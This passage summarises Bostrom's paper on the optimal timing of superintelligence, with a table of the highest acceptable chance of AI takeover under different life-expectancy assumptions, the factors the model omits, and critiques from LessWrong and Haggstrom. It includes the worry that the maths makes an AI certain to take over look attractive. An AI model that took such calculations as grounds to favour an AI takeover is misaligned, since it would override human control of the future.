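In the model, failure kills everyone instantly. Bostrom deliberately leaves out simulations, aliens and trade between superintelligences, which are among the main reasons to think people might survive a takeover. The table shows how his limit changes if every failure is a takeover and half of people survive it. In the middle column, the survivors live the 40 years they would have had anyway, and in the last column, they live as long as they would have after a success. The bottom row uses Bostrom's more modest case, in which success gives people only 20 extra years.

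| Life expectancy after a success | Highest acceptable chance of takeover if everyone dies | If half survive and live 40 years | If half survive and live as long as after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 98.6% | 100% |
| 60 years | 33% | 50% | 67% |

"Acceptable" here means only that average life expectancy goes up. When success would bring 1,400 years, whether people survive a takeover hardly changes the limit unless the AI gives the survivors much longer lives. If it does, building an AI that is certain to take over looks better for existing people than building nothing, because a 50% chance of 1,400 years is worth far more than 40 years. The participant feared readers would draw this conclusion. When the benefits of success are smaller, the death toll changes the limit substantially even if survivors gain nothing.

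The calculation gives no weight to future generations or to human control of the future, and it compares launching now only with never launching. It also leaves out risk aversion. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, even though the flip leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom adds some of these complications in later models. When safety research can lower the risk over time, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. In many of his models, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

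In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper as vague support for developing AI faster, whatever its caveats. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the purely person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it worth studying as part of a more complicated ethics. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, rejected the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was concerned for himself as well as for distant generations, since he is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.
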